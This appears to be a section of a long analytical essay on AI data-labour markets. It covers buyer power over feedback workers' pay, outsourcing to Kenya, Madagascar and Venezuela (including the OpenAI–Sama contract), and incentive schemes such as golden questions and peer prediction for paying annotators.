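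Many buyers don't seem to calculate the most profitable wage. Dube, Manning and Naidu (2019), in *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers*, found that wages cluster at round numbers in both online and ordinary labour markets. They attribute this more to employers settling for a convenient figure than to workers being drawn to round numbers. This is weak evidence that buyers refrain from using their power to hold pay down. When workers barely respond to pay, a buyer loses little by rounding, so we would expect buyers with a lot of power to set wages imprecisely.

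The most serious evidence against this view comes from a different kind of online market, where workers name their own price. Stanton and Thomas (2025), in *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, studied about 170,000 hourly jobs posted on a large freelancing site between 2008 and 2010. In an average month, 16,600 people applied for work and 1,100 were hired. Yet those hired earned an estimated $1.97 an hour more than the least they would have accepted, while buyers gained an estimated $2.27 an hour. Workers received 46 per cent of the total gain.

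These workers benefited because buyers found searching difficult. The average buyer considered only 18 applicants and saw real differences between them, so an applicant could ask for more than her minimum without losing the job to someone cheaper. The data are old, but 113 workers surveyed in 2023 reported charging 23 to 38 per cent above their costs, close to the model's estimate for the earlier period.

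The 46 per cent is a share of the gain, and the 9 per cent is a share of everything the worker produces, so the two can't be compared directly. In the example of the $10 hour and the $2 minimum, 46 per cent of the $8 gain would be $3.68, making the wage $5.68, or 57 per cent of the $10. That is still far more than 91 cents. Much of the difference may depend on who sets the price. Feedback work is closer to Mechanical Turk in this respect, since the vendor usually announces a rate and the worker accepts or declines it.

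The figure of 0.1 also describes a market that no longer exists. Even before Mechanical Turk closed, much chatbot feedback came through managed platforms that hire people for weeks at an hourly rate. In an experiment with Uber that Caldwell and colleagues describe, the central estimate of the elasticity was around 2, and drivers who could also work for its rival Lyft responded more strongly to pay than those who could not. This suggests that the elasticity depends heavily on workers' alternatives, which makes the number of other places they can work especially important for data workers.

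### A few laboratories at the top of the chain

Most of the money for chatbot feedback seems to come from a handful of AI developers, although hundreds of companies collect or label data. Mercor, a vendor that hires professionals and other contractors to judge and improve model answers, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91 per cent came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

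In the simplest model of a market with a few large buyers, workers care only about pay, and the elasticity of labour supply each buyer faces is the market's elasticity divided by the buyer's market share. If the market elasticity is 1, a buyer with a quarter of the market faces an elasticity of 4 and pays workers 80 per cent of the value of their work. A buyer with half the market faces an elasticity of 2 and pays 67 per cent.

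Laboratories seldom deal with workers directly, so they exert their power first on vendors. Many vendors depend on one or two clients that can take their orders elsewhere. TELUS has warned that its clients could push for lower prices if they consolidate, Silva reports. Mercor charges a flat percentage fee (SiliconANGLE, 2025), so a lower price can reduce workers' pay by the same percentage. If a laboratory pays $40 an hour and the vendor keeps a quarter, the worker gets $30. If the laboratory cuts its price to $36 and the vendor still keeps a quarter, the worker gets $27.

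Scale AI's upheaval shows how quickly a vendor's position can change. In June 2025, Meta agreed to buy 49 per cent of the company for $14.3 billion. Google had reportedly provided a fifth of Scale's revenue, about $150 million. It soon cut ties, apparently to keep its plans from a competitor, and other clients followed. A month later, Scale announced that it would cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. Scale told Silva that there was "no evidence linking the Meta investment to contributor earnings or opportunities".

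Much of the business Scale lost probably went to other vendors. Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $100 million in March 2025 to more than $450 million by September, and former Scale clients may account for part of the growth, according to SiliconANGLE. When work moves between vendors, workers can end up with better pay or have to take more unpaid tests.

Concentration alone doesn't determine pay, because a few rich buyers can still compete hard for scarce workers. Mercor advertises average rates of $90 an hour across its projects, well above what general labellers get. If three laboratories want the same cardiologists, they may bid against one another. Workers have less bargaining power when thousands of others could do the same work.

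### The Mercor pay cut of November 2025

On 11 November 2025, Mercor told general workers on a project called Musen that it was ending because of "project scope changes", as Business Insider first reported. Musen had employed some 5,000 people at its peak. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that the contractors had been analysing videos for Meta's Instagram and Facebook and had expected to continue until December. Shortly after the announcement, Mercor offered them places on a project called Nova at $16 an hour instead of $21. One contractor who moved said the tasks were almost the same.

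Mercor's emails presented Nova as steadier work, with higher caps on weekly hours. Mercor's head of communications, Heidi Hagberg, called the claims "inaccurate" without elaborating, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, said that the job descriptions and training materials had made clear that Musen was temporary. Longer hours could make up for the lower rate, but someone who had worked 30 hours a week at $21 would need to work more than 39 hours at $16 to earn the same $630.

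If Mercor had cut the rate on a continuing project by $5, or 24 per cent, the elasticities in the table predict that workers would have offered about 3 per cent fewer hours with an elasticity of 0.1, about 42 per cent fewer with 2, and about two thirds fewer with 4. Because these predictions differ so much, the number of workers who took the Nova offer would be very informative about the elasticity, but it isn't public.

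Even that number would need careful interpretation, because Musen had closed and workers were choosing between $16 and whatever else they could find. According to Wilkins, in *AI Companies Are Treating Their Workers Like Human Garbage*, one worker told Business Insider that people had wanted to boycott the new project but couldn't afford to. That fits the monopsony account well, though the rate could also have fallen because the labels were worth less. It is also unclear whether Mercor or its client kept the $5.

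### Treating data as labour

If each worker faces a powerful buyer alone, one remedy is for workers to bargain together. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) extend this idea well beyond paid annotation. They argue that technology companies treat the data people produce while searching, posting or shopping as exhaust, free for companies to collect. Under "data as labor", the people who produced the data would have a claim to payment, ideally based on how much their contribution improved a model.

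The proposal relies on the Mechanical Turk results. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues reason that if even small buyers there faced elasticities far below 1, the largest platforms must have still more power over the people whose data they use. They report even smaller elasticities in their own early work on a Microsoft scheme that pays people loyalty points for searching with Bing. They acknowledge that Microsoft, where two of the five authors worked, might benefit if users came to see themselves as producers.

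They look to competition and government for some of the pressure, but their most distinctive idea is a data labour union. It would control a platform's access to its members' data, negotiate a price, and cut off the supply if talks failed. It could also certify the quality of the data and help members earn more. Losing one user matters little to Google or Facebook, but losing millions at once would matter. Similarly, a vendor that cuts feedback workers' pay by $1 loses a few of them if each decides alone, but could lose them all if they decide together.

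The common objection to paying for ordinary online activity, that scrolling and searching don't feel like work, hardly applies to people who spend an evening comparing chatbot answers. A harder problem is working out what one contribution is worth. Removing a single label from a set of 40,000 will usually change almost nothing, even though the model couldn't exist without the whole set. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues hope that methods for tracing a prediction back to its training data will help, but accept that many difficulties remain.

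Others worry that higher prices would mean less work. Stanton and Thomas used their model of the freelancing site to simulate a 10 per cent charge on buyers. Buyers posted fewer jobs, which left both buyers and workers worse off, even when workers received the proceeds. They also point to an experiment by Horton in which buyers posted fewer jobs after facing a $3 minimum wage.

Where buyers have strong monopsony power, though, a moderate wage floor can increase the amount of work. Take the buyer that values an hour at $10 and pays $8 for 100 hours, with a labour supply elasticity of 4. If a union or a law sets the wage at $9, workers will offer about 160 hours. The buyer takes them all because it still gains $1 on each hour and can no longer lower the wage by hiring less. Its profit falls from $200 to $160. A floor of $11 would end the work. The researchers' VoxEU article says that in research,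 buyers who hold pay down may end up with datasets that are too small.

A union could only hold out for $9 if the buyer couldn't hire other people at $8. Naidu made this point to Good Authority about worker-owned platforms, which he thinks will always be at a disadvantage unless workers can restrict the supply of labour. Restricting it for general feedback work would mean organising people in many countries who mostly never meet. Some of them, like the worker on Musen, can't afford to turn down the next offer.

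## The view that the work is hidden and rests on global inequality

Economists who study buyers' power think the distance between workers makes bargaining harder. Many sociologists think AI companies benefit from that distance and help to create it. They argue that the companies keep the people who label data and check and correct AI systems outside the firm, often in poorer countries, and out of public view. In Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli says data workers "are purposely hidden by the companies that produce AI".

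The claim that the work is hidden and the claim that it rests on global inequality each need their own evidence, because a company can hide workers in Ohio, and workers in Nairobi could be widely known and still badly paid.

### Ghost work and its three functions

The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computational social scientist Siddharth Suri gave this hidden labour its best-known name in their book *Ghost Work* (2019). The Social Science Research Council defines ghost work as the undervalued human labour that companies use to build and maintain the automation of websites and apps. People do it on demand, in short tasks or projects, through platforms such as Mechanical Turk or companies such as Sama.

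Gray and Suri also argue that automation keeps creating such work, because each advance leaves new tasks that only people can do. They call this the "paradox of automation's last mile". Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020), in *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, give an example from image labelling. Once software could tell a dog from other animals, buyers began to order more detailed labelling, in which people assign every pixel to a part of the picture. A category label cost a buyer one or two cents, while labelling every pixel cost a few dollars.

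Tubaro and her co-authors surveyed 908 workers on a French platform and interviewed 89 people who did small online tasks. They sorted the tasks into three groups by function.

In preparation, the work done before the system works, people record five ways of asking a voice assistant about the weather, or circle the tomatoes in pictures of salads. One unemployed 25-year-old had no idea what the tomatoes were for, and supposed they "must be useful to someone".

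Workers verify an AI system's output after its release. J., a woman in the study, spent six months listening to short clips of people talking to a virtual assistant and correcting its transcripts. The assistant was already on sale, and its users didn't know she was listening.

In impersonation, people do work that a machine is supposed to do. A start-up sold luxury travel recommendations that supposedly came from an algorithm, while workers in Madagascar did everything by hand. Impersonation isn't always fraud. The founders of Julie Desk, a scheduling assistant, answered every request themselves for eight months to learn what the software would have to do. After they built it, a human operator still approved each reply.

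Writing example answers for a chatbot counts as preparation. Comparing two answers is harder to classify, because the worker checks a trained model's output and her judgement then helps to train the model further. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) extends the scheme from platforms to outsourcing firms and describes how instructions differ between kinds of task.

### From Paris to Antananarivo

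The argument about inequality starts with the boundary of the firm. A technology company's employees can press for a share of its profits, but a data worker employed by a vendor can't, because the vendor doesn't have those profits and the technology company isn't her employer. Sociologists call this approach relational inequality theory, and *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) applies it to data work in France, Madagascar and Venezuela.

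The researchers found that French companies looked for workers in France and in poorer French-speaking countries with old ties to it. Madagascar, a former French colony, is their clearest case. About a quarter of its people speak French, foreign investors get favourable terms in its free zones, and local firms have served overseas clients since the 1990s, for instance by running call centres. Those firms added data work to their services. The researchers interviewed 180 Malagasy workers and observed four companies in the capital, Antananarivo.

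Some workers there did tasks that were presented as the work of AI. Several French retail chains had installed cameras that supposedly spotted shoplifters automatically, but people on the outskirts of Antananarivo were watching the footage. The workers were often recent graduates who hoped for something better later. They had employment contracts, an office and colleagues, and they earned about as much as people in other local outsourcing jobs. But many contracts were short, firms often paid late, and wages lagged behind inflation.

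Venezuela had hardly any tradition of exporting computer services, but when its currency collapsed, educated people went online to earn dollars. They worked alone through international platforms and did some of the worst-paid tasks in the study. Solving a thousand captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, paid $0.50 to $1.50. A set of selfies for training face recognition paid $3 to $5, and workers worried about where the pictures would end up.

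The colonial pattern therefore describes France's suppliers better than the trade as a whole. Workers in Egypt, where only 3 per cent of people speak French, do data work for clients in China and the Gulf. Poverty and a usable language seem to matter everywhere, but a shared colonial past is relevant only for some buyers.

### OpenAI's contract with Sama

The best documented case involves an American buyer, OpenAI, and a vendor in Nairobi, Sama. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), an investigation for TIME magazine, draws on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and on interviews with four Sama employees who had worked on the project.

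GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model trained on a vast amount of text from the web, was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. OpenAI wanted a second model to detect such text, both to keep it from ChatGPT's users and to remove it from future training data. Sama's workers labelled the examples from which this detector learned, so they were training a filter rather than the reward model, which learns from comparisons of answers.

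From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages, ranging from about 100 words to well over 1,000. About three dozen workers read and labelled them, in separate teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture, murder or suicide in graphic detail. All four workers interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read.

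OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Most of the workers were junior labellers on a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus a bonus of about $70 for the explicit material. After tax they took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, and the senior staff who checked their work could make up to $2. Take-home pay was therefore between 11 and 16 per cent of the rate OpenAI paid. Sama said that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checks and team leaders.

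Sama disputed several other points.

| Point in dispute | Perrigo's account | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers had only the option of group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time |

A worker who reads 250 passages a shift has about two minutes for each, compared with nearly eight minutes if she reads 70. Sama would not say which jobs paid close to $3.74.

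OpenAI confirmed that Sama's workers had contributed to the detector. It said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It had understood that workers could refuse any material without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure.

The relationship ended over a different project. In February 2022, Sama began collecting violent and sexual images for OpenAI and delivered a sample of 1,400, for which OpenAI paid $787.50. A billing document listed some of them under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Within weeks, Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. Sama said OpenAI had sent instructions mentioning illegal categories only after the work had started, and said it had dismissed the people who failed to vet the request. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images, blamed a miscommunication, and said it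 hadn't opened the files. The text contracts had a stated value of about $200,000, but OpenAI put their final value at about $150,000.

Managers gave employees another reason, which was TIME's investigation into Sama's content moderation for Facebook. It was published on 14 February, and three days later Sama's chief executive told senior staff that the OpenAI work would end. Most of the labellers moved to projects without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One labeller recalled that when Sama said it wanted to spare them such material, they replied that "it was a way to provide for our families". Supporters of data work could quote that answer too, although people can want a job that harms them when the alternative is less money or none.

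### What secrecy does for buyers

Perrigo couldn't establish whether other vendors had worked on the same detector, because OpenAI, like most large developers, does not name its outsourcers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose about their models, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from changes to the questions and the list of companies. But most of the companies scored in both years did worse in 2025, and the first edition in 2023 had found every company opaque about data labour.

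Workers also know little about their clients. The nonsense project names on Remotasks are one example. According to *The Secret Life of Data Labelers*, employers hand out tasks without identifying the client or the purpose, and warn workers not to discuss the work. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, describes a worker whose non-disclosure agreement stopped her from telling even her psychotherapist what she did. She could say only that she worked for a call centre, which made the therapy useless.

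Buyers have a legitimate reason for some of this secrecy. A rival who sees a project's instructions can learn what a laboratory plans to build, which is apparently why Google left Scale AI when Meta bought a stake in it. But that doesn't justify keeping a worker from talking to her therapist about her work.

Secrecy also helps companies present their products as automatic. Tubaro and colleagues noticed that French and international platforms advertised preparation openly but said much less about verification and impersonation. Customers may feel deceived if they learn that people do part of a supposedly automatic job, and may feel worse if they learn that strangers listen to recordings from their kitchens.

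Unnamed vendors also make it easier for a buyer to deny responsibility. Silva reports that when data workers have gone to court, including in Kenya, Google and Meta have said the vendor was the employer. Yet a Sama worker who had worked on Meta's AI products told Tech Policy Press that "everything was on their software", meaning Meta's.

Secrecy may also lower pay, because labellers who don't know who the client is can't estimate what their work is worth. A labeller earning $1.32 an hour would have a reason to ask for more if she knew that the client paid $12.50.

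### Mapping the supply chain from below

Because companies disclose so little, researchers have turned to the people who did the work. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) combines the knowledge of university researchers, a data-rights organisation and the African Content Moderators Union. Five of the eight authors belong to the union. Content moderators decide which posts a social network should remove, and companies use their decisions to train automatic filters.

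Over seven months, union members listed the companies they knew, including firms that had changed their names or described data work as "call centre services". The team then searched company websites for offices and clients and mapped the results. The team traced 17 firms, six with headquarters in Africa, five in North America and four in Europe. Ten currently operate in Africa, across 43 of its 55 countries, mostly for American and European clients. The map is good evidence of where firms operate, but its employee counts are unreliable. It lists more than three million employees for Africashore, which is almost certainly an error, and the 410,000 for Teleperformance Nigeria looks like the parent group's worldwide total.

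The union also circulated a questionnaire, and 81 people answered at least part of it. Only 14 of 63 had ever had a contract of more than a year. Most of those who reported their hours worked more than eight a day, though fewer than half had contracts that required it. Of the 58 who answered a question about pay, 47 earned $500 a month or less, compared with a Kenyan average of $590. (The paper gives 42, apparently leaving out the five who earned under $100.) Low pay, emotional stress and fear of reprisals for speaking up were each a problem for more than four fifths of respondents.

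Most of these people were former moderators in Kenya, and 48 of the 68 who named an employer had worked for Sama. Only three had worked solely as data labellers. Pidoux and colleagues call the survey exploratory and don't claim it is representative. The survey is weak evidence about people who compare chatbot answers, in Kenya or elsewhere.

### Workers who research their own workplaces

A workers' inquiry goes further by letting workers choose the questions. The method dates from 1880, when Karl Marx sent French workers a list of 100 questions about their jobs. He thought only they could describe their conditions fully, and hoped that answering would help them organise. The Data Workers' Inquiry has revived the method for AI. Between 2023 and 2025, 25 data workers from ten countries produced 21 works, including reports, comics, podcasts and films.

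Miceli, Dinika and colleagues explain the procedure in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*. The project pays each worker €35 an hour for 50 to 70 hours, the rate for a junior researcher in Germany. The worker takes a short course in research methods, chooses a question, interviews colleagues and decides how to present the answers. Local lawyers check the result before publication.

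Workers' own research can uncover things that an outsider would probably miss. Botlhokwa Ranta, a former moderator at Sama, interviewed other migrant women there about sexual violence and about visas that tied them to their jobs. She learned that some migrant workers were stranded in Nairobi after losing their jobs, and the project helped set up a fund that got 11 women home. In Germany, three moderators at TELUS Digital made a podcast about their work for Meta despite strict non-disclosure agreements, using false names and distorted voices.

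The project accepts only workers who already take part in organising, because people with experience and contacts can better judge the risk of speaking out. These workers are also more likely to have had a bad time at work. An inquiry like this can establish that something happens and how, but not how common it is. Oxford Economics' survey of people still working on Outlier has the opposite bias, so neither group represents data workers in general.

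### Extraction or low local wages

Critics of the sociologists' account can offer the simpler explanation that pay is low because wages are low where the workers live. A vendor in Nairobi has to pay only slightly more than other local employers, whoever the client is.

AFP (2025) reports that Scale's Outlier listed work at $30 to $50 an hour for experts, for example in biology or Malay, while Scale's Remotasks paid about one US cent for tasks that could take hours. The jobs differ too much for a fair comparison, so the gap in pay doesn't show whether the work rests on global inequality. Scale also told Silva that Remotasks workers earn at least their local minimum wage.

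Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, made a closer comparison. According to Silva, it found that crowd workers in poorer countries had substantially worse conditions than those in richer ones, even when they did the same tasks for the same client at least as well. This counts against the idea that they earn less because they produce less. But it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, because a buyer who pays each worker just enough to beat her local alternatives would produce the same pattern.

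The local-wage explanation fits Madagascar well, since data workers there earned about the same as others in outsourcing. It also fits Sama, where a junior labeller's basic pay of 21,000 shillings was far more than the 13,440 that the control group averaged in the earlier Nairobi trial, although many people in that group had no job. According to the trial, Sama's pay was 2.5 times the formal minimum wage, but Perrigo notes that the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour, more than most of the OpenAI team took home. Both comparisons can be right because Kenya has no single minimum wage.

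Venezuela fits less well, because demand for cheap labour alone doesn't explain why one platform temporarily limited Venezuelans to 10 per cent of the tasks in international projects. The platform wanted a mix of nationalities and was unhappy with the quality of Venezuelan work, which Tubaro and colleagues blame on power cuts, slow connections and old computers. Venezuelans had to compete for the tasks still open to them.

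Those who speak of extraction also reply that low local wages themselves need explaining. Tubaro and colleagues draw on research into global supply chains, according to which a few powerful buyers keep many suppliers competing for orders. This holds down pay and leaves suppliers little room to move into better-paid work. On this account, the buyers help preserve the poverty that makes labour cheap. That is plausible for industries that employ a large part of a country's workforce, but data work in Kenya or Madagascar is probably too small to have much effect on general wages.

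Their argument is more convincing about how buyers and workers divide the gains. Doubling a junior labeller's take-home pay would have cost about $1.32 an hour before any extra tax, or 11 per cent of what OpenAI was paying. Low wages in Nairobi explain why nobody had to pay her that much, but they don't show that OpenAI couldn't have afforded it.

### How far the Kenyan evidence reaches

Much of the evidence comes from Kenya, possibly because it has English-speaking workers, an active moderators' union and a good deal of attention from foreign reporters. Newer studies often recruit in similar ways. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed Kenyan data workers through a messaging channel run by a workers' collective, so it also reached people who had chosen to join one.

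Cases from elsewhere suggest that outsourcing to people with few options is common. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, Miceli recalls young people labelling data in the slums of Buenos Aires and Syrian refugees in Bulgaria labelling satellite images for drones. The claim that the work is hidden extends to rich countries too. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, uses the term "ghost workers" for data workers in the United States.

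Other features of the Kenyan cases apply less well to other feedback workers. In the French survey, just over two thirds of the workers had another job, and few did data tasks full time. The psychological harm at Sama came from reading or watching abuse for whole shifts, whereas NVIDIA told the people who compared answers for its dataset to skip harmful requests. Red-teamers have to provoke a model into producing harmful material, so their work is much closer to that of the labellers in Nairobi than choosing between two answers about tax is.

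## The view that poor feedback is a problem of contract design

Suppose a data worker earns 20 cents for comparing two chatbot answers, whether she spends five minutes reading both and checking the facts or clicks on one after ten seconds. Economists who study contracts blame bad labels more on terms like these than on bad workers. They ask what buyers get for their money and which terms would give workers an incentive to take care. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the premise that feedback "is elicited through a mechanism, not passively observed".

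### Paying for care that the buyer can't see

The usual tool is the principal-agent model, which describes how to pay someone whose effort the payer can't fully observe. The buyer (the principal) announces the terms, and the worker (the agent) then decides how careful to be. The terms must meet two conditions. Expected pay must make up for the effort and leave the worker at least as well off as her next best option would, or she will turn the job down. She must also be better off being careful than careless, or she will take the job and click at random.

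Because the buyer can't watch her read, it checks some of her labels. One way is to use golden questions, which are tasks with known answers mixed into the work. Suppose a batch contains ten of them. A careful worker gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, a careless one guesses and gets 50 per cent, and being careful over the whole batch costs $3 in time and effort. A bonus B makes care worthwhile if

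B × (chance of passing with care − chance of passing without) ≥ $3

| Score needed for the bonus | Careful worker passes | Careless worker passes | Smallest bonus that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 out of 10 | 59.9% | 0.1% | $5.02 |
| 8 or more | 98.8% | 5.5% | $3.21 |

The bonus for a perfect score has to be larger because four in ten careful workers miss it. But on average the buyer pays a careful worker slightly less under the strict rule ($3.01) than under the lenient one ($3.17). Under the lenient rule, a careless worker earns about 18 cents on average for doing nothing, so the buyer has to pay more to make careful work worthwhile. Under the strict rule, however, a worker puts in $3 of effort for a 60 per cent chance of $5.02. Most people are risk-averse, meaning they dislike such gambles, so in practice the buyer would probably have to offer more than $5.02.

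The lenient rule, however, gives workers less reason to stay careful. A worker who eases off until her accuracy on golden questions falls from 95 to 90 per cent still passes 93 per cent of the time. Her expected bonus falls by only 19 cents, compared with $1.26 under the strict rule.

### Why checking against experts works badly for preferences

Golden questions need known answers, but many comparisons have none, because two careful people can prefer different answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a worker in this situation. She judges each pair carefully with probability η, which the buyer wants to know, and otherwise flips a coin. When she is careful, she chooses like a random member of the population, so if 60 per cent of people prefer answer A, she picks A with a probability of 60 per cent.

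The usual check is to have an expert label a sample of the same pairs and count how often the two agree. If a careful worker prefers A with probability p and the expert does so with probability q, then

P(agree) = 1/2 + 2η(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

When p and q are both 0.95, a fully careful worker agrees with the expert 90.5 per cent of the time. When both are 0.6, she agrees only 52 per cent of the time. Someone flipping coins agrees 50 per cent of the time, so it would take several thousand checks to tell the careful worker from the coin-flipper reliably.

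Liu and colleagues calculated the fewest checks that any method would need on four real preference datasets. On three of them, it took 100 to 500 checks per worker to bring errors down to a reasonable level, even for a checker who knew exactly what share of people preferred each answer. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner. If a worker produces 1,000 labels a week and an expert has to redo several hundred of them, the buyer might as well hire the expert to do the labelling, but would then need someone to check the expert's work. The buyer can't judge a worker by the finished chatbot either, because its training mixes her labels with many other people's.

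Under their alternative, self-consistency monitoring, the buyer shows a worker some pairs twice and counts how often she makes the same choice. A worker who chooses at random matches herself half the time. A careful worker does so with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for honest changes of mind. With δ at 0.02, a careful worker matches herself 99 per cent of the time, and one who is careful on only 80 per cent of pairs does so 89 per cent of the time. If the buyer instead compared their choices with an expert's, on pairs that split people 60 to 40, the same two workers would match the expert 52 and 51.6 per cent of the time.

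The method depends on careful people rarely changing their minds, and the 0.02 figure is assumed, not measured. In simulations with larger values, self-consistency monitoring still usually did better. But the model uses the same δ for all pairs, while people probably change their minds most often on close calls, where expert checks also do worst. A worker can also be consistent without being careful, for example by always picking the longer answer without reading either.

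### How much checking a bonus needs

Liu and colleagues then assess the value of the checks when pay depends on them. They compare a real buyer with a benchmark buyer who can see exactly how careful the worker is and pay her accordingly. The real buyer sees only n checks, so a careful worker may earn less through bad luck. If she is risk-averse, she needs extra pay to accept that risk, which leaves the buyer worse off than in the benchmark.

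With an all-or-nothing bonus, this shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for large n. With linear pay, which rises steadily with the share of checks passed, it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and no other contract improves on that rate. If these rates held exactly, a buyer making 100 checks per worker would need about 320 to halve the shortfall with a bonus, but only 200 with linear pay.

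A buyer can't tell from the rates how many checks are enough, because that depends on how much the worker dislikes risk and how informative each check is. If she cared only about her average pay, and nothing limited how much the buyer could dock her, a single check would be enough. She would accept a large reward for passing and a large fine for failing, as long as her average pay was acceptable.

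The shortfall shrinks slowly under a bonus because workers can adjust their effort to the pass mark. A machine being tested for faults can't do this, so the chance of a wrong verdict falls exponentially as the number of tests grows. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example asks 100 golden questions and still requires 80 per cent. A worker with 90 per cent accuracy now passes more than 99 per cent of the time, so she has almost no reason to aim for 95. To keep her at 95, the buyer has to raise the pass mark close enough to 95 that she sometimes fails through bad luck.

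Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, extend this result to many other kinds of check, including quality scores for answers that workers write themselves. In their model, the buyer estimates how careful a worker is from her answers to golden questions, and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough. The rate is again 1/√(n log n). They still see a reason to prefer a bonus to linear pay, since a pass mark gives the buyer clearer control over how careful the worker will be.

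### What makes a good golden question

The model suggests that golden questions should have answers that nearly everyone who reads carefully would give. When people split evenly on a question, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the worker was careful. Golden questions should also look like the rest of the work, because otherwise workers can spot them and make an effort only on those.

To find such questions, Liu and colleagues run a reward model over the dataset and pick the pairs where it predicts people's preference with the most confidence. They tested this on six public datasets. On most of them, more than 90 per cent of the most confident tenth of predictions matched the existing labels. They suggest using between a few tens and a hundred golden questions, because workers can more easily learn to game a small set.

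They also ran an experiment with 90 workers on Prolific. Each worker saw nine pairs of answers and chose the safer one in each pair. Two of the pairs were golden questions, and workers who got both right earned a bonus worth half their base payment. For 45 workers, the golden questions were ordinary-looking pairs with a clear answer. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added line identifying each as an attention check and giving the answer to select. The researchers then compared accuracy on the remaining seven pairs.

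| Type of golden question | Accuracy of workers who got both right | Accuracy of workers who missed at least one | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 |

The ordinary-looking questions were only slightly better at separating accurate workers from inaccurate ones. On seven pairs, 11.1 points is about 0.8 of a pair per worker, and 7.0 points is about 0.5. With only 45 people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. All seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, so the result may not apply to close calls. The experiment tests whether golden questions can identify careful workers. Because every worker could earn the bonus, it can't show whether a bonus makes anyone more careful, and answering that requires field evidence on pay.

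### When a chatbot can do the work

In these models, a careless worker guesses at random, but a real worker may be able to copy a good answer from a chatbot. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate that as many as 40 per cent of workers on Mechanical Turk used a chatbot to cheat on a summarising task. Some buyers also show workers an AI model's suggested label and ask them to correct it.

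When workers check a model's suggestions and are paid only for accuracy, a better model makes careful checking more expensive to buy. Suppose checking a suggestion costs the worker 10 cents of effort and always catches a mistake. If the model is wrong one time in ten, checking raises her accuracy by 10 percentage points, so the buyer has to pay $1 per correct label to make checking worth her effort. If the model is wrong one time in a hundred, the buyer has to pay $10. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that the cost grows without limit as the model improves under any rule that pays only for accuracy, including ordinary golden questions and checks of whether workers agree.

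They propose sentinel tasks, in which the buyer deliberately shows a wrong suggestion and pays the worker for correcting it. If 5 per cent of tasks are sentinels and each correction earns $2, checking is worth 10 cents per task on average, however good the model is. In simulations with survey and protein data, a sentinel-based design cost roughly 70 to 80 per cent less for the same precision. The simulated workers responded to pay exactly as the theory assumes, so real savings could be much smaller. The buyer also can't plant mistakes in a chatbot that the worker uses privately. The buyer would have to find tasks that the chatbot gets wrong, and it's unclear what "wrong" would mean in a comparison with no correct answer.

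### Paying workers by how their answers relate

Peer prediction pays workers according to how their answers relate to other workers' answers, so the employer doesn't need to know the correct ones. The simplest version pays two workers when they agree, but then everyone can get paid by choosing the first answer every time. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a version for comparisons that removes this loophole.

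It involves three workers and three answers. Ana compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Carl compares C with A. A verdict counts as +1 if the worker prefers the answer named first and −1 if not. Ana's pay, on top of any flat fee, is

(Ana × Ben) − (Ana × Carl)

Suppose Ana prefers A. This gives her some reason to think A is good and B is poor, so she might put a 60 per cent chance on Ben preferring C to B and a 40 per cent chance on Carl preferring C to A. Ben's verdict then averages 0.2 and Carl's −0.2, so she expects 0.2 − (−0.2) = 0.4 if she answers honestly and −0.4 if she lies. If all three always choose the answer named first, she gets 1 − 1 = 0.

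Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is each worker's best choice when the others are honest. They also prove that workers can't earn more by all adopting another strategy, although they earn the same if they all reverse every answer. When they tried the rule on existing data about people's tastes in sushi and music, honest answers still earned more than misreports, even though the data didn't fit the assumptions perfectly.

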